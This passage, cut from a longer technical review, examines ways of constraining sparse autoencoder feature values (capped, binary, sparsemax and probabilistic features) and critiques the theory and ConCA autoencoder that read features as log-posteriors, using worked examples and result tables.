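The penalty is zero when the average equals the target and rises on both sides of it, so it also penalizes features for concepts rarer than the target. A feature that is 1 on every token in Arabic script and 0 on all others would have an average of 0.0013 in Bricken and colleagues' data. Its penalty would be 0.135, which is higher than the penalty for the feature whose average is four times the target. A single target for all features also conflicts with reading their values as probabilities, because the average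 of each calibrated feature must equal the frequency of its concept.

A worse problem is that a feature can meet the target without being sparse. If its value is 0.05 on every input, its average equals the target and the penalty is zero. The Stanford notes state that a feature with such a low average must have values mostly near 0. That is correct, since at most 10% of its values can be 0.5 or higher. But a value near 0 can still carry information. If a feature alternates between 0.04 and 0.06 and its direction has length 50, its contribution to the reconstruction changes by 1 from one input to the next.

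An autoencoder with 100 features, trained with this method on 10-by-10-pixel patches of photographs, learned to detect edges at different positions and angles. The method in the notes computes the averages over the whole training set before each update, which would be impractical with the billions of activations that researchers now use.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Group Sparse CNNs for Question Classification with Answer Sets*, set targets for the average activity of groups of features as well as single features. On questions from a car insurance website, a classifier was right 51.2% of the time without any sparsity penalty and 51.4% with the penalty on single features. Adding the group penalty raised this to 53.5%, or 55.4% when the groups were initialized from the answers to the questions. These figures measure classification accuracy, so they don't show whether the features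 became easier to interpret.

### Pushing capped values towards 0 and 1

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) tried to fix the problem of the constant feature. They took word vectors from GloVe and word2vec, which represent each word by 300 numbers, and rewrote each vector with 1,000 features. They rejected the sigmoid because it never gives an exact zero, and the ordinary ReLU because its values have no maximum, which makes it hard to say how active a feature is. Their capped ReLU replaces negative scores with 0 and scores above 1 with 1.

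One of the two penalties on these values is the square of the amount by which a feature's average exceeds a target of 0.15. It is zero for averages at or below the target, so a feature for a rare concept isn't penalized. Unlike L1, it also discourages features that are active on every input. Suppose each word activates exactly one of two features at a value of 1. The L1 penalty is the same whether one feature covers every word or each covers half of them. With a target of 0.5, the penalty on averages is 0.25 if one feature covers every word and 0 if each covers half.

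The other penalty is z(1 − z) for each feature value z, which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. A feature fixed at 0.15 has no penalty on its average, but this second penalty adds 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13 for every word. A feature that is 1 on 15% of words and 0 on the rest has neither penalty.

The effect is easy to work out for a single feature with a direction of length 1, as in the earlier comparison of penalties. The loss is

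(x − z)² + λz(1 − z)

and the best values of z are as follows:

| x | L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | z(1 − z), λ = 0.2 | z(1 − z), λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With a small λ, the penalty lowers values below 0.5 and raises values above it. At λ = 1 the two terms in z² cancel, leaving x² + z(1 − 2x), which is lowest at z = 0 if x is below 0.5 and at z = 1 if x is above it. The penalty then makes the feature binary, even though the encoder can still produce values in between. Subramanian and colleagues used a weight of 1, but their directions could vary in length, and longer directions need a larger weight for the same effect, such as a weight of 4 for a direction of length 2.

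At similar reconstruction error, adding this penalty made the features 22% sparser on GloVe and 67% sparser on word2vec. Subramanian and colleagues then showed people the four words with the highest values for a feature, mixed with one word that had a low value, and asked which word didn't belong. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 68% of the time with features from GloVe and 75% with features from word2vec, compared with 28% and 42% with features from an earlier sparse method that used an L1 penalty.

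The gain is large, but the test reveals little about the effect of the upper limit. It uses only each feature's highest values, and the two methods also differ in their encoders and in how they enforce sparsity. Subramanian and colleagues did compare L1 with the two new penalties within their own autoencoder. The new penalties gave more coherent features at a given reconstruction error, but coherence was measured only with an automatic score. The features were also slightly worse than the original vectors at predicting how similar people find two words. Because similarity comes in degrees, one would expect pushing values to 0 and 1 to harm these predictions.

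### Binary features

If the values must be exactly 0 or 1, a feature can't represent strength. For example, halving the activation (0.6, 0.8), which equals d₃, gives (0.3, 0.4). An ordinary autoencoder represents this weaker activation without error by giving d₃ the value 0.5. A binary one can only output (0.6, 0.8) or (0, 0), and the squared error is 0.25 either way. It needs two features to represent both activations exactly, for example two that each have half of d₃ as their direction. One is active on the weaker activation, and both are active on the stronger one.

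Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, accept this loss to remove weak values, which are often hard to interpret. High values of one of their ordinary features occurred inside Python documentation strings, while low values occurred in all kinds of other text. More generally, an autoencoder might encode uninterpretable information in the exact size of its values, which is impossible when the values are binary.

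One encoder applies TopK and then replaces every positive value with 1. Training through this step uses a straight-through estimator based on the slope of a sigmoid. That slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 and about 0.02 at a score of 4, so features with scores near 0 change fastest. Stretching the sigmoid with a temperature of 2 made training more stable.

Quirke and colleagues also tried the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the scores and replaces a hard choice between options with a smooth approximation. It was unstable with TopK, so they invented a selection rule called GroupMax, which divides the features into k equal groups and keeps the highest score in each. Suppose k is 2 and the scores are 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5 in one group and 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 in the other. TopK would keep 3.0 and 2.0, while GroupMax keeps 3.0 and 1.0. Because GroupMax keeps only one feature per group, it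 has the drawbacks described earlier for false groupings, except that training can decide which concept goes in which group.

Most of the experiments used skip-transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one component of a language model from that component's input, and a skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output. The language models were SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. To score a feature, Quirke and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write an explanation from examples covering the feature's whole range of values. Llama then used the explanation to judge 50 texts on which the feature was active and 50 on which it wasn't. It judged whole texts in one version of the test and a highlighted token in another.

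In every layer of the smaller model and at every k, binary features scored at least as well as ordinary ones on highlighted tokens when each feature was weighted equally. But binary transcoders harmed the language model's predictions more, and some of their features were active far too often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%.

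Such features hardly affect a plain average, but they strongly affect one that weights each feature by how often it is active. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one is active on half of the tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, while the weighted average is 0.57. On the smaller model, weighting by frequency turned the advantage of the binary features into a slight disadvantage. The plain average suits someone browsing a dictionary one feature at a time, while the weighted average is better for explaining a particular activation, because frequent features will appear in most explanations.

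Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary features for most purposes. They suspect, but cannot prove, that the information once held in weak values moved into the frequent features, and that neural activations may never separate completely into interpretable parts. A simpler possibility is that many concepts vary by degree, and a binary dictionary needs extra features to represent them, as it did for the halved activation.

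Other results in the same paper are more favourable. On SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features were ahead by every measure:

| Test on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted tokens, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Whole texts, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Highlighted tokens, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Whole texts, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These figures come from one training run, while those for the smaller model are averages over three. On the smaller model, binary features were also 2 to 7 points better at detecting labelled concepts from a few features in three of four layers, and about 5 points worse in the first layer. The reversal after weighting is therefore uncertain, although the frequent features are a real problem.

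A feature can also score highly and still make mistakes. One binary feature with perfect scores was active on words such as "search", "searching" and "quest", but close reading found other uses of these words where it was inactive. The test missed this because its inactive texts were chosen at random, and random texts rarely contain the word "search". Binary features are easier to describe, but their zeros need as much checking as those of any other feature. Quirke and colleagues propose mixing binary and ordinary features in one dictionary, which makes sense if only some concepts come in degrees.

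A separate line of work tries to prevent frequent features during training. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use a step function without TopK, so the number of active features can vary freely. To keep it low, they penalise two properties of each batch. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of the batch, the first penalty is

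−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

This penalty is based on entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a random quantity. The full entropy of a yes/no variable has a second term for the "no" cases, which this formula omits. A feature adds 0.07 to the penalty if it is active on 1% of inputs, and a maximum of 0.53 if it is active on 37%. Above 37% the penalty falls, reaching zero for a feature that is always active. Such a feature would do little harm, since it acts like part of the offset b.

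The second penalty is the covariance between features, which measures how much more or less often two features are active together than expected by chance. This penalty discourages duplicates but also favours absorption. Suppose 20% of inputs show animals and 5% show dogs. If the "dog" and "animal" features are both active on dogs, their covariance is 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.04. If "animal" is inactive on dogs, it is active on only 15% of inputs, and the covariance is 0 − 0.05 × 0.15 = −0.0075, which is much closer to zero.

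Binary values don't show which of the active features matter most on an input, so Cho and colleagues rank them by surprise. An active feature gets the score log₂(1 − p), which is close to 0 for a rare feature and −1 for one that is active half of the time. They then counted the features that ranked high on enough inputs and had a language model judge how well each fitted its explanation. Here are the results for TopK and binary autoencoders on Llama 3.2:

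| Model and layer | Features counted, TopK | Features counted, binary | Average score, TopK | Average score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.389 | 0.324 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.402 | 0.308 |

Cho and colleagues report that their method extracts the most interpretable features everywhere except in layer 5. Its average scores and reconstruction accuracy are lower than TopK's in every row. They attribute the low scores to the additional features being complex and hard to put into words, and they point out that the binary autoencoder has the higher average score once some low-scoring features are removed. Removing low scores raises any average, so that comparison is weak support. The ranking by surprise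 also places common features near the bottom, so the test mostly omits the kind of feature that caused trouble for Quirke and colleagues.

To recover some information about how strongly each feature is active, Cho and colleagues also combine several binary values into one number before decoding. With three bits, the values 1, 0 and 1 form the binary number 101, or 5, which the decoder receives as 5/7. If strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rounding caused all of the error, a second bit would cut the typical error by two thirds. In layer 11 of the 1B model, it cut the error by only 30%, and four bits cut it by 40%. Most of the error in that autoencoder must therefore come from something other than rounding, such as the choice of directions or of active features.

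### Values that sum to one

Sparsemax limits all the values together. It subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold set so that the results add up to 1. For the scores (0.6, 0.8, 1.0), the threshold is about 0.47, which gives (0.13, 0.33, 0.53). For (3, 4, 5), the threshold is 4, which gives (0, 0, 1). Unlike softmax, sparsemax can produce exact zeros, and it does so without a sparsity penalty or a choice of k.

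The second list of scores is five times the first, so the number of active features depends on the scale of the scores. Any feature whose score is at least 1 below the highest is set to zero. If the scores are proportional to the activation, a long activation will have fewer active features than a short one that points in the same direction. If all scores are equal, every feature is active, even if the scores are equal because no concept is present, since the features can't all be zero.

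The total of 1 also limits the decoder to weighted averages of the directions, whereas non-negative values alone would allow any point in a cone. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as treating concepts as points instead of directions, because the reconstruction must lie inside the shape whose corners are the dictionary entries. With d₁, d₂ and d₃, that shape is a triangle, and the activation (0.6, 0.8) is the corner where d₃ has a value of 1. The halved activation (0.3, 0.4) lies outside the triangle. The closest point in the triangle is 0.45 d₁ + 0.55 d₂, which doesn't use d₃, so a weaker "red square" would turn into a mixture of "red" and "square".

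Hindupur and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by computing the scores from distances. Their autoencoder, SpaDE, gives each feature a reference point wᵢ among the activations and sets

f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₘ‖²)

An activation now belongs to the features with the nearest reference points, so its length matters as well as its direction. The factor λ still controls sparsity. If the reference points are d₁, d₂ and d₃ and the activation is (0.6, 0.8), the squared distances are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. With λ = 1 the values are (0, 0.3, 0.7), and with λ = 5 they are (0, 0, 1). A plain L1 penalty would be constant here, so the training penalty instead multiplies each value by the squared distance to its reference point, which moves the points towards the data.

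The design has a clear advantage when one concept lies among others, because the flat boundary of a single ReLU feature cannot separate that concept from the rest. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial two-dimensional clusters. On a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had F1 scores of at most 0.5, while SpaDE's best feature scored 1.

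SpaDE can also use more features for concepts that vary along more dimensions. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions along which the cluster varied. SpaDE, ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active features for each cluster.

On activations from the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the features that best matched single classes, with perfect F1 scores for a few classes, such as French horns and petrol pumps. The dictionary had only 200 features, and the images came from ten classes. All of these tests used concepts that exclude one another, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't carry over to a token that is at once a noun, in French and part of a legal citation. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE,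 if too sparse, can split a concept into features for special cases.

In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine sparsemax with attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model uses. Here the activation replaces the current token, and the dictionary entries replace the earlier ones. The scores and the reconstruction come from the same dictionary entries, through different learned matrices.

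One experiment kept only a few features per class from activations of the image model CLIP and measured how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet images. With ten features per class, an ordinary ReLU autoencoder reached 22%. Using attention with ReLU gave 24%, sparsemax with an ordinary encoder gave 40%, and sparsemax with attention gave 42%. Sparsemax therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With all 49,152 features available, the four versions were within 1.5 points of each other, so the benefit comes from concentrating the information in fewer features.

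The results on text are harder to judge. On GPT-2 Small with 3,072 features, sparsemax had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.005, against 0.014 for TopK with k = 32. The main text does not give the number of active features for sparsemax, and its lower error may come from using more of them. Doubling the dictionary size also raised the error of sparsemax from 0.005 to 0.038, and doubling it again lowered the error to 0.004, which suggests that some training runs went wrong.

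Sparsemax adapts the number of active features to each input, and Wang and colleagues present the result as the right number. That number depends on the scale of the scores, which the learned matrices set, and training adjusts these matrices only to reduce reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that reconstruction error can favour mixed features, so a number found this way needs checking too. On ImageNet, sparsemax activated an average of 24 features per input. When Wang and colleagues retrained other autoencoders with k = 24 instead of 32 and tested them on images of food, BatchTopK improved slightly on all five measures, while TopK improved on three and got worse on two.

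### Separating concepts by their known limits

Limits on feature values make the values easier to read and, under strict conditions, can also determine the feature directions. Bounded component analysis, which Cruces introduced in signal processing in 2010, is based on this second use. Erdogan described a further class of algorithms for it in 2013.

Suppose each activation is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, where the feature values z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 1 and the directions a₁ and a₂ are unknown. If every combination of values can occur, the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a square, and the activations fill a parallelogram whose sides are a₁ and a₂. The edges therefore give the directions. This works even if the two concepts are strongly correlated, because correlation changes how densely the points fill the parallelogram but doesn't move its edges. Independent component analysis, a better-known method for separating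 mixed signals, requires the sources to be statistically independent.

For example, suppose both values are 0 in 40% of cases and 1 in another 40%, and each concept is present alone in 10%. Their correlation is 0.6. One of Erdogan's criteria divides the spread of the recovered values, measured by the square root of the determinant of their covariance matrix, by the product of their ranges, which is the size of the smallest box that contains them. For the true values, this gives 0.2/1 = 0.2. Principal component analysis would return the sum z₁ + z₂ and the difference z₁ − z₂, which are uncorrelated. Their spread is 0.4, but each has a range of 2, so the result is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Maximising the criterion therefore selects the true concepts over the uncorrelated mixtures.

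Knowing the range of a concept's values also fixes their scale, which sparsity alone does not. If the values run from 0 to 1, the only remaining ambiguity is whether 1 means the concept is present or absent.

The conditions are hard to meet in a language model because they require every combination of extreme values to occur, and some combinations are impossible when one concept contains or excludes another. For example, every dog is an animal, so one corner of the parallelogram is missing and the activations form a triangle, with three edges for two concepts. The edges could equally well represent "animal" and "dog" or "animal" and the merged direction that appears in absorption. Rare concepts cause a similar problem. Two independent concepts that each appear on 0.13% of tokens will occur together about once in 600,000 tokens, and three or more such concepts will almost never occur together.

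The standard method also needs at least as many dimensions as concepts, but under superposition there are more concepts than dimensions. Noise is another problem because it blurs the edges of the data. None of the autoencoders described above uses this method, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied it to the activations of language models. It seems most promising for a few common concepts in a small part of the activation, where every combination of those concepts can occur.

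### Features that are active with a certain probability

Another approach, the variational autoencoder, makes the features random. The encoder outputs a probability distribution for each feature, and the decoder receives a value drawn from it. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises the training loss as a reconstruction term plus a weight β times the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed distribution called the prior. When the features are binary, researchers call them Bernoulli latents. The encoder then outputs a probability q for each feature, and the decoder receives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

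This penalty looks like the one in the Stanford notes, but it applies to each input separately instead of to an average over inputs. With a prior of 0.05, the penalty is 3.0 for a feature that is certainly active on an input and 0.05 for one that is certainly inactive. The difference between these values acts much like an L0 penalty.

Randomness also prevents the encoder from hiding information in small differences, since a decoder that receives only zeros and ones can hardly tell 0.04 from 0.06. For a single feature with a direction of length 1, the average squared error is

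(x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the penalty that Subramanian and colleagues added by hand, with a weight of 1. Here it arises from the random draws and pushes q towards 0 or 1, while the KL term pulls q back towards the prior.

The q with the lowest loss can be a true posterior. Suppose that x is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that the prior is the concept's real frequency. If β = 2σ², the q with the lowest loss is the probability that the concept is present given x. With a prior of 0.05 and an observed x of 1, this probability is 0.89 if the noise variance is 0.1, but only 0.28 if it is 0.25. The same activation leads to very different probabilities depending on how much noise the researcher assumes, and a wrong assumption gives values between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated.

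## Treating features as log-probabilities

Keeping feature values between 0 and 1 gives them the range of a probability, but it doesn't give a reason to expect probabilities in the activations. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the autoencoder with a low-rank part, offers one by arguing that learning to predict the next token makes a language model's final-layer activations approximately a linear mixture of log-posteriors. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refined this claim and used it to design an autoencoder called ConCA.

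If the claim is right, a feature's value should be the logarithm of a probability, so a sparsity penalty should act on the exponentials of the values. The log-probability interpretation is less secure than that inference, because its proof has a gap and the experiments don't test whether the exponentials behave like probabilities.

### From next-token prediction to log-posteriors

The argument starts from a model of how text arises. Each concept takes one value from a fixed list, such as past, present or future for tense. The concepts produce both the text so far, t, and the next token, and they are the only link between the two. Concepts may depend on one another in any way. Let c stand for one combination of values, with one value for each concept, and let A and B be two possible next tokens. The derivation then has five steps:

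1. A language model's last step takes the dot product of the activation x with an output vector w for every token, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. The denominator of the softmax is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when two tokens are compared: (w_A − w_B) · x = ln p(A | t) − ln p(B | t).
2. Bayes' rule gives, for every combination c, p(A | t) = p(c | t) p(A | c) / p(c | t, A).
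3. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over all combinations, weighting each by p(c | A). The left side stays the same because it doesn't depend on c.
4. Do the same for B and subtract: (w_A − w_B) · x = Σ [p(c | A) − p(c | B)] ln p(c | t) + constant − remainder. The constant comes from p(A | c) and p(B | c), which don't depend on the text so far. The remainder comes from p(c | t, A) and p(c | t, B), which do.
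5. For an activation with n numbers, write n such equations, each comparing a different token with B. Solving them for x gives x = M ln p(c | t) + b − remainder.

Here ln p(c | t) is a list with one entry for every combination, and M is a matrix of fixed weights. If the remainder is small enough to ignore, the activation is a linear mixture of log-posteriors.

The derivation assumes that the model's predictions match the true probabilities of the next token. It also applies only to the final layer, because only those activations enter the softmax directly. Many of the autoencoders described so far were trained on earlier layers, where the derivation gives no reason to expect log-posteriors.

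### From combinations to single concepts

The 2025 theorem covers the log-posteriors of combinations of concepts, not of single concepts. Thirty concepts that are each present or absent form more than a billion combinations. The probability of "past tense" is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that include it. Adding probabilities isn't a linear operation on their logarithms, so even a perfect linear unmixing of the activation would not recover single concepts.

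The 2026 theorem replaces this list with a much shorter one that holds the log-posterior of each value of each concept, which makes 60 entries for 30 yes/no concepts. This requires the posterior of a combination of values to be approximately the product of the posteriors of the individual values, so that its logarithm is approximately the sum of their logarithms. Liu and colleagues show that this approximation becomes accurate on average as the text determines the concepts more closely.

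An average can hide large errors, however, because it gives hardly any weight to improbable combinations, and those have the largest logarithms. Suppose a text is almost certainly about a dog:

| Combination | Posterior | Product of single posteriors | Logarithm of posterior | Logarithm of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and animal | 0.98 | 0.9702 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Animal but not dog | 0.01 | 0.0198 | −4.6 | −3.9 |
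| Neither | 0.01 | 0.0002 | −4.6 | −8.5 |
| Dog but not animal | 0 | 0.0098 | −∞ | −4.6 |

The KL divergence between the two distributions is just 0.04, but the logarithms agree closely only in the first row, and the mixture uses all four. The per-concept theorem is therefore least reliable for concepts that contain or exclude one another.

Liu and colleagues compared the two theorems on artificial data with five yes/no concepts and a network with ten-dimensional activations. A linear classifier identified the concepts with 92% accuracy. They take this as support for the per-concept theorem, which needs ten log-posteriors here, over the joint one, which needs 32. But a linear classifier needs only one direction for each yes/no concept, so five dimensions could be enough whichever theorem is right. The revised version of *I Predict Therefore I Am* also no longer requires as many dimensions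 as there are combinations of concept values.

### How plausible the conditions are

The 2026 theorem has three conditions. The diversity condition requires n + 1 tokens whose output vectors differ in n independent directions, so that the equations in step 5 have a single solution. This is plausible because a vocabulary contains far more tokens than an activation has numbers. Liu and colleagues checked it on three Pythia models by searching a large random sample of tokens for the most independent set. In each model, only the last few directions contributed very little. These still matter somewhat because solving the equations magnifies errors along weak directions.

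The low-entropy condition requires the text so far to determine the values of all concepts almost completely. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty, and for a yes/no concept it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Liu and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier for each of 27 concepts and measuring how uncertain its predictions were on held-out words. Most concepts had an entropy between 0.1 and 0.3 bits in Pythia-70M, and below 0.15 bits in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B.

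These figures are limited evidence because the condition concerns all concepts together. A thousand independent concepts with 0.1 bits each would have a combined entropy of 100 bits. There is also unusually little uncertainty about the tested concepts. Most are properties of the word the model has just processed, such as whether "accepts" is a third-person form, whereas the meaning of "bank" may depend on later words. Finally, low entropy shows only that the classifiers' predictions are confident, and they may be overconfident.

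This condition also conflicts with the purpose of the method. In the limit of zero entropy, every posterior is 0 or 1, so the theorem is supposed to be most accurate for concepts that need only a yes or no, and less accurate for the intermediate probabilities that make it attractive to treat features as log-probabilities.

The regularity condition limits how much a single next token reveals about the concepts. Two tokens, each seen alone, must suggest nearly the same distribution of concepts, and the permitted difference shrinks as the entropy falls. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable because each token relates to few concepts and each concept to many tokens. The condition clearly fails for some pairs, such as an Arabic letter and the word "the", which suggest different scripts with near certainty. It applies only to the n + 1 tokens in the equations, but these must also differ enough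 to satisfy the diversity condition.

### The gap in the proof

A small numerical example, which neither paper includes, shows a difficulty with the regularity condition. The example has one concept, present half of the time, and two possible tokens, A and B. When the concept is present, the next token is A in 90% of cases and B in 10%. When it is absent, the percentages are reversed. The table compares the exact value of (w_A − w_B) · x with the value of the log-posterior mixture. The constant is zero here.

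| Posterior of the concept | Exact value | Log-posterior mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 3.68 |
| 0.999 | 2.19 | 5.53 |

The exact value levels off just below 2.2, because even when the concept is certain, it leads to A only 90% of the time. The mixture grows without limit. The remainder is the difference between the two, so it grows as entropy falls.

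The regularity condition is meant to prevent this, and it excludes the example because the two tokens are too informative. Suppose instead that the shares are 51% and 49%. At a posterior of 0.999, the exact value is 0.04 and the mixture is 0.14. The error is much smaller than before, but only because all the quantities are smaller, and it has grown relative to the exact value.

The published proof has the same weakness. *Concept Component Analysis* uses a lemma to dismiss the remainder, but the remainder contains ln p(c | t, A) and ln p(c | t, B), while the lemma bounds the difference between two averages of ln p(c | t). That difference is the mixture. If the lemma holds, the regularity condition makes the mixture vanish, and the theorem describes an activation that hardly depends on the text.

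*I Predict Therefore I Am* adds another condition to control the remainder. For every combination, ln p(c | t, A) and ln p(c | t, B) may differ by at most δ, and δ must approach zero. By step 2 of the derivation, this difference equals

ln p(A | c) − ln p(B | c) − (w_A − w_B) · x

The first two terms don't depend on the text, so the last term can change by at most 2δ from one text to another. As δ approaches zero, the activation again stops depending on the text. The paper's explanation mentions only the combinations relevant to the text, which would weaken this objection, but its formula covers every combination.

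The equation with the remainder still holds, and in some cases the remainder disappears. Suppose token A occurs only when the concept is present and token B only when it is absent. Then (w_A − w_B) · x is exactly ln p(present | t) − ln p(absent | t), plus a constant. This is the most extreme violation of the regularity condition, since each token fully reveals whether the concept is present. Reading values as log-probabilities is therefore most credible for concepts that decide which tokens can come next, such as the script or language of the next word, and less credible for a concept like a sad mood, which only makes some words a little more frequent.

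Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments support linearity more than they support log-posteriors. In one experiment, they used the difference between the activations of paired words, such as "actor" and "actress", as a concept's direction, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart. Each of the 27 classifiers responded strongly to its own concept's direction and much less to the others, in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families. A network that encoded each concept's strength along its own direction would give the same result, even if that strength were not a log-posterior.

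### Why the penalty must move

The earlier objection to an L1 penalty on log-probabilities applies even if the theorem is right. Three lists of probabilities for three concepts show how large the effect is:

| Probabilities | L1 on the logarithms | L1 on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 9.22 | 1.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.08 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, one concept is almost certainly present and two are almost certainly absent, which is the result a researcher hopes for. This row gets the largest penalty of any row when the penalty is applied to the logarithms, but the smallest when it is applied to the probabilities.

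The two penalties also differ in how strongly they pull on each concept. L1 on the logarithms pulls all of them towards zero equally strongly. If u is a log-probability, the penalty on its exponential grows at the rate eᵘ, which is the probability itself, so it pulls 99 times as strongly on a concept with probability 0.99 as on one with probability 0.01. This penalty barely affects improbable concepts and mainly suppresses those that seem to be present, including the ones that really are.

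### The ConCA autoencoder

ConCA resembles an ordinary sparse autoencoder without the ReLU. It computes

z = N(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

where E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, a and b are offsets, and N is a normalisation step. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|g(z₁)| + |g(z₂)| + … + |g(zₘ)|)

where α is the weight of the penalty and g stands in for the exponential. Liu and colleagues leave out the ReLU because the theorem describes a linear mixture, which they try to undo with a linear step. The normalisation is there to reduce overfitting, because many different sparse solutions can fit the same activations.

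They tried four options for N. LayerNorm rescales all the values on one input to a standard average and spread. GroupNorm does the same within groups of features, and BatchNorm does it for each feature across a batch of inputs. Dropout sets random values to zero during training. With three choices of g, this gives 12 variants.

A true exponential is hard to train with because ConCA does not keep z below zero. A value of 5 would add 148 to the penalty, and a value of 10 about 22,000. The three substitutes, SoftPlus, ELU and SELU, grow only in proportion to z when z is large. SoftPlus is ln(1 + eᶻ). ELU is eᶻ − 1 for negative values and z for positive ones, and SELU is ELU with different scales on the two sides.

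SoftPlus preserves the purpose of the penalty, but ELU seems to reverse it. For a log-probability, ELU gives p − 1, and its absolute value is 1 − p, which is largest when the concept is absent:

| Probabilities | L1 on SoftPlus values | L1 on ELU values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.99 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.08 | 0 |

SELU has the same problem because it multiplies p − 1 by about 1.76. Adding 1 to ELU, or leaving out the absolute value, would correct the direction. The paper describes neither change, so eight of the 12 variants, as described, reward the presence of every concept. The main comparisons all use SoftPlus, so they are not affected.

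This apparent mistake had surprisingly little effect on the results. With GroupNorm on Pythia-70M, all three functions scored between about 0.725 and 0.73 on the main test, which measures correlation with known concepts. Changing α from 0.00005 to 0.1 also made little difference to most variants. Since the penalty's direction and strength seem to matter little, the penalty is probably not the main reason for ConCA's results.

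Liu and colleagues also tried the true exponential on Pythia-70M, after limiting the activations to a fixed range to keep training stable. Its correlations were 0.70 to 0.71, compared with 0.73 for SoftPlus, and its squared error was about 40% higher. They conclude that SoftPlus is the better choice in practice. Problems with optimisation could explain the difference, but the result does not support the idea that the exact exponential matters.

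Without a ReLU, ConCA's encoder is linear, so it can't separate more independent quantities than the activation has numbers. The paper mentions this only as a general risk of having more concepts than dimensions. An activation of Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, and each of ConCA's 32,768 features is a weighted sum of them before normalisation. If the activation mixes thousands of log-posteriors, most features must contain traces of several. Ordinary autoencoders try to remove such traces by setting small values to zero, which requires a nonlinear step.

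### The counterfactual-pair test

To check whether a feature has found a log-posterior, Liu and colleagues need an independent estimate of it. They obtain one from pairs of words that differ in a single concept. The pairs cover 27 concepts collected by Park and colleagues, including "accept" and "accepts", "Austria" and "Vienna", and "April" and "avril". The number of pairs per concept ranges from 4 to 228. The test has four steps:

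1. For each concept, train a linear classifier on the final-layer activations of the paired words. Its score is an estimate of the log-odds, ln p − ln(1 − p).
2. Pass the same activations through the autoencoder and take the exponential of every feature value.
3. Compute the correlation of every exponentiated feature with every classifier's score.
4. Assign a different feature to each concept so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and report the average.

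Liu and colleagues trained all the autoencoders on 200 million tokens. These are the average correlations for four of the methods:

| Language model | TopK | p-annealing | ConCA with BatchNorm | ConCA with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
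| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

BatchTopK scored slightly below TopK, and ConCA scored about the same with GroupNorm as with LayerNorm. Liu and colleagues give rough ranges of 0.70 to 0.80 for ConCA and 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary autoencoders, but one of the ordinary autoencoders, trained with p-annealing, reached 0.76.

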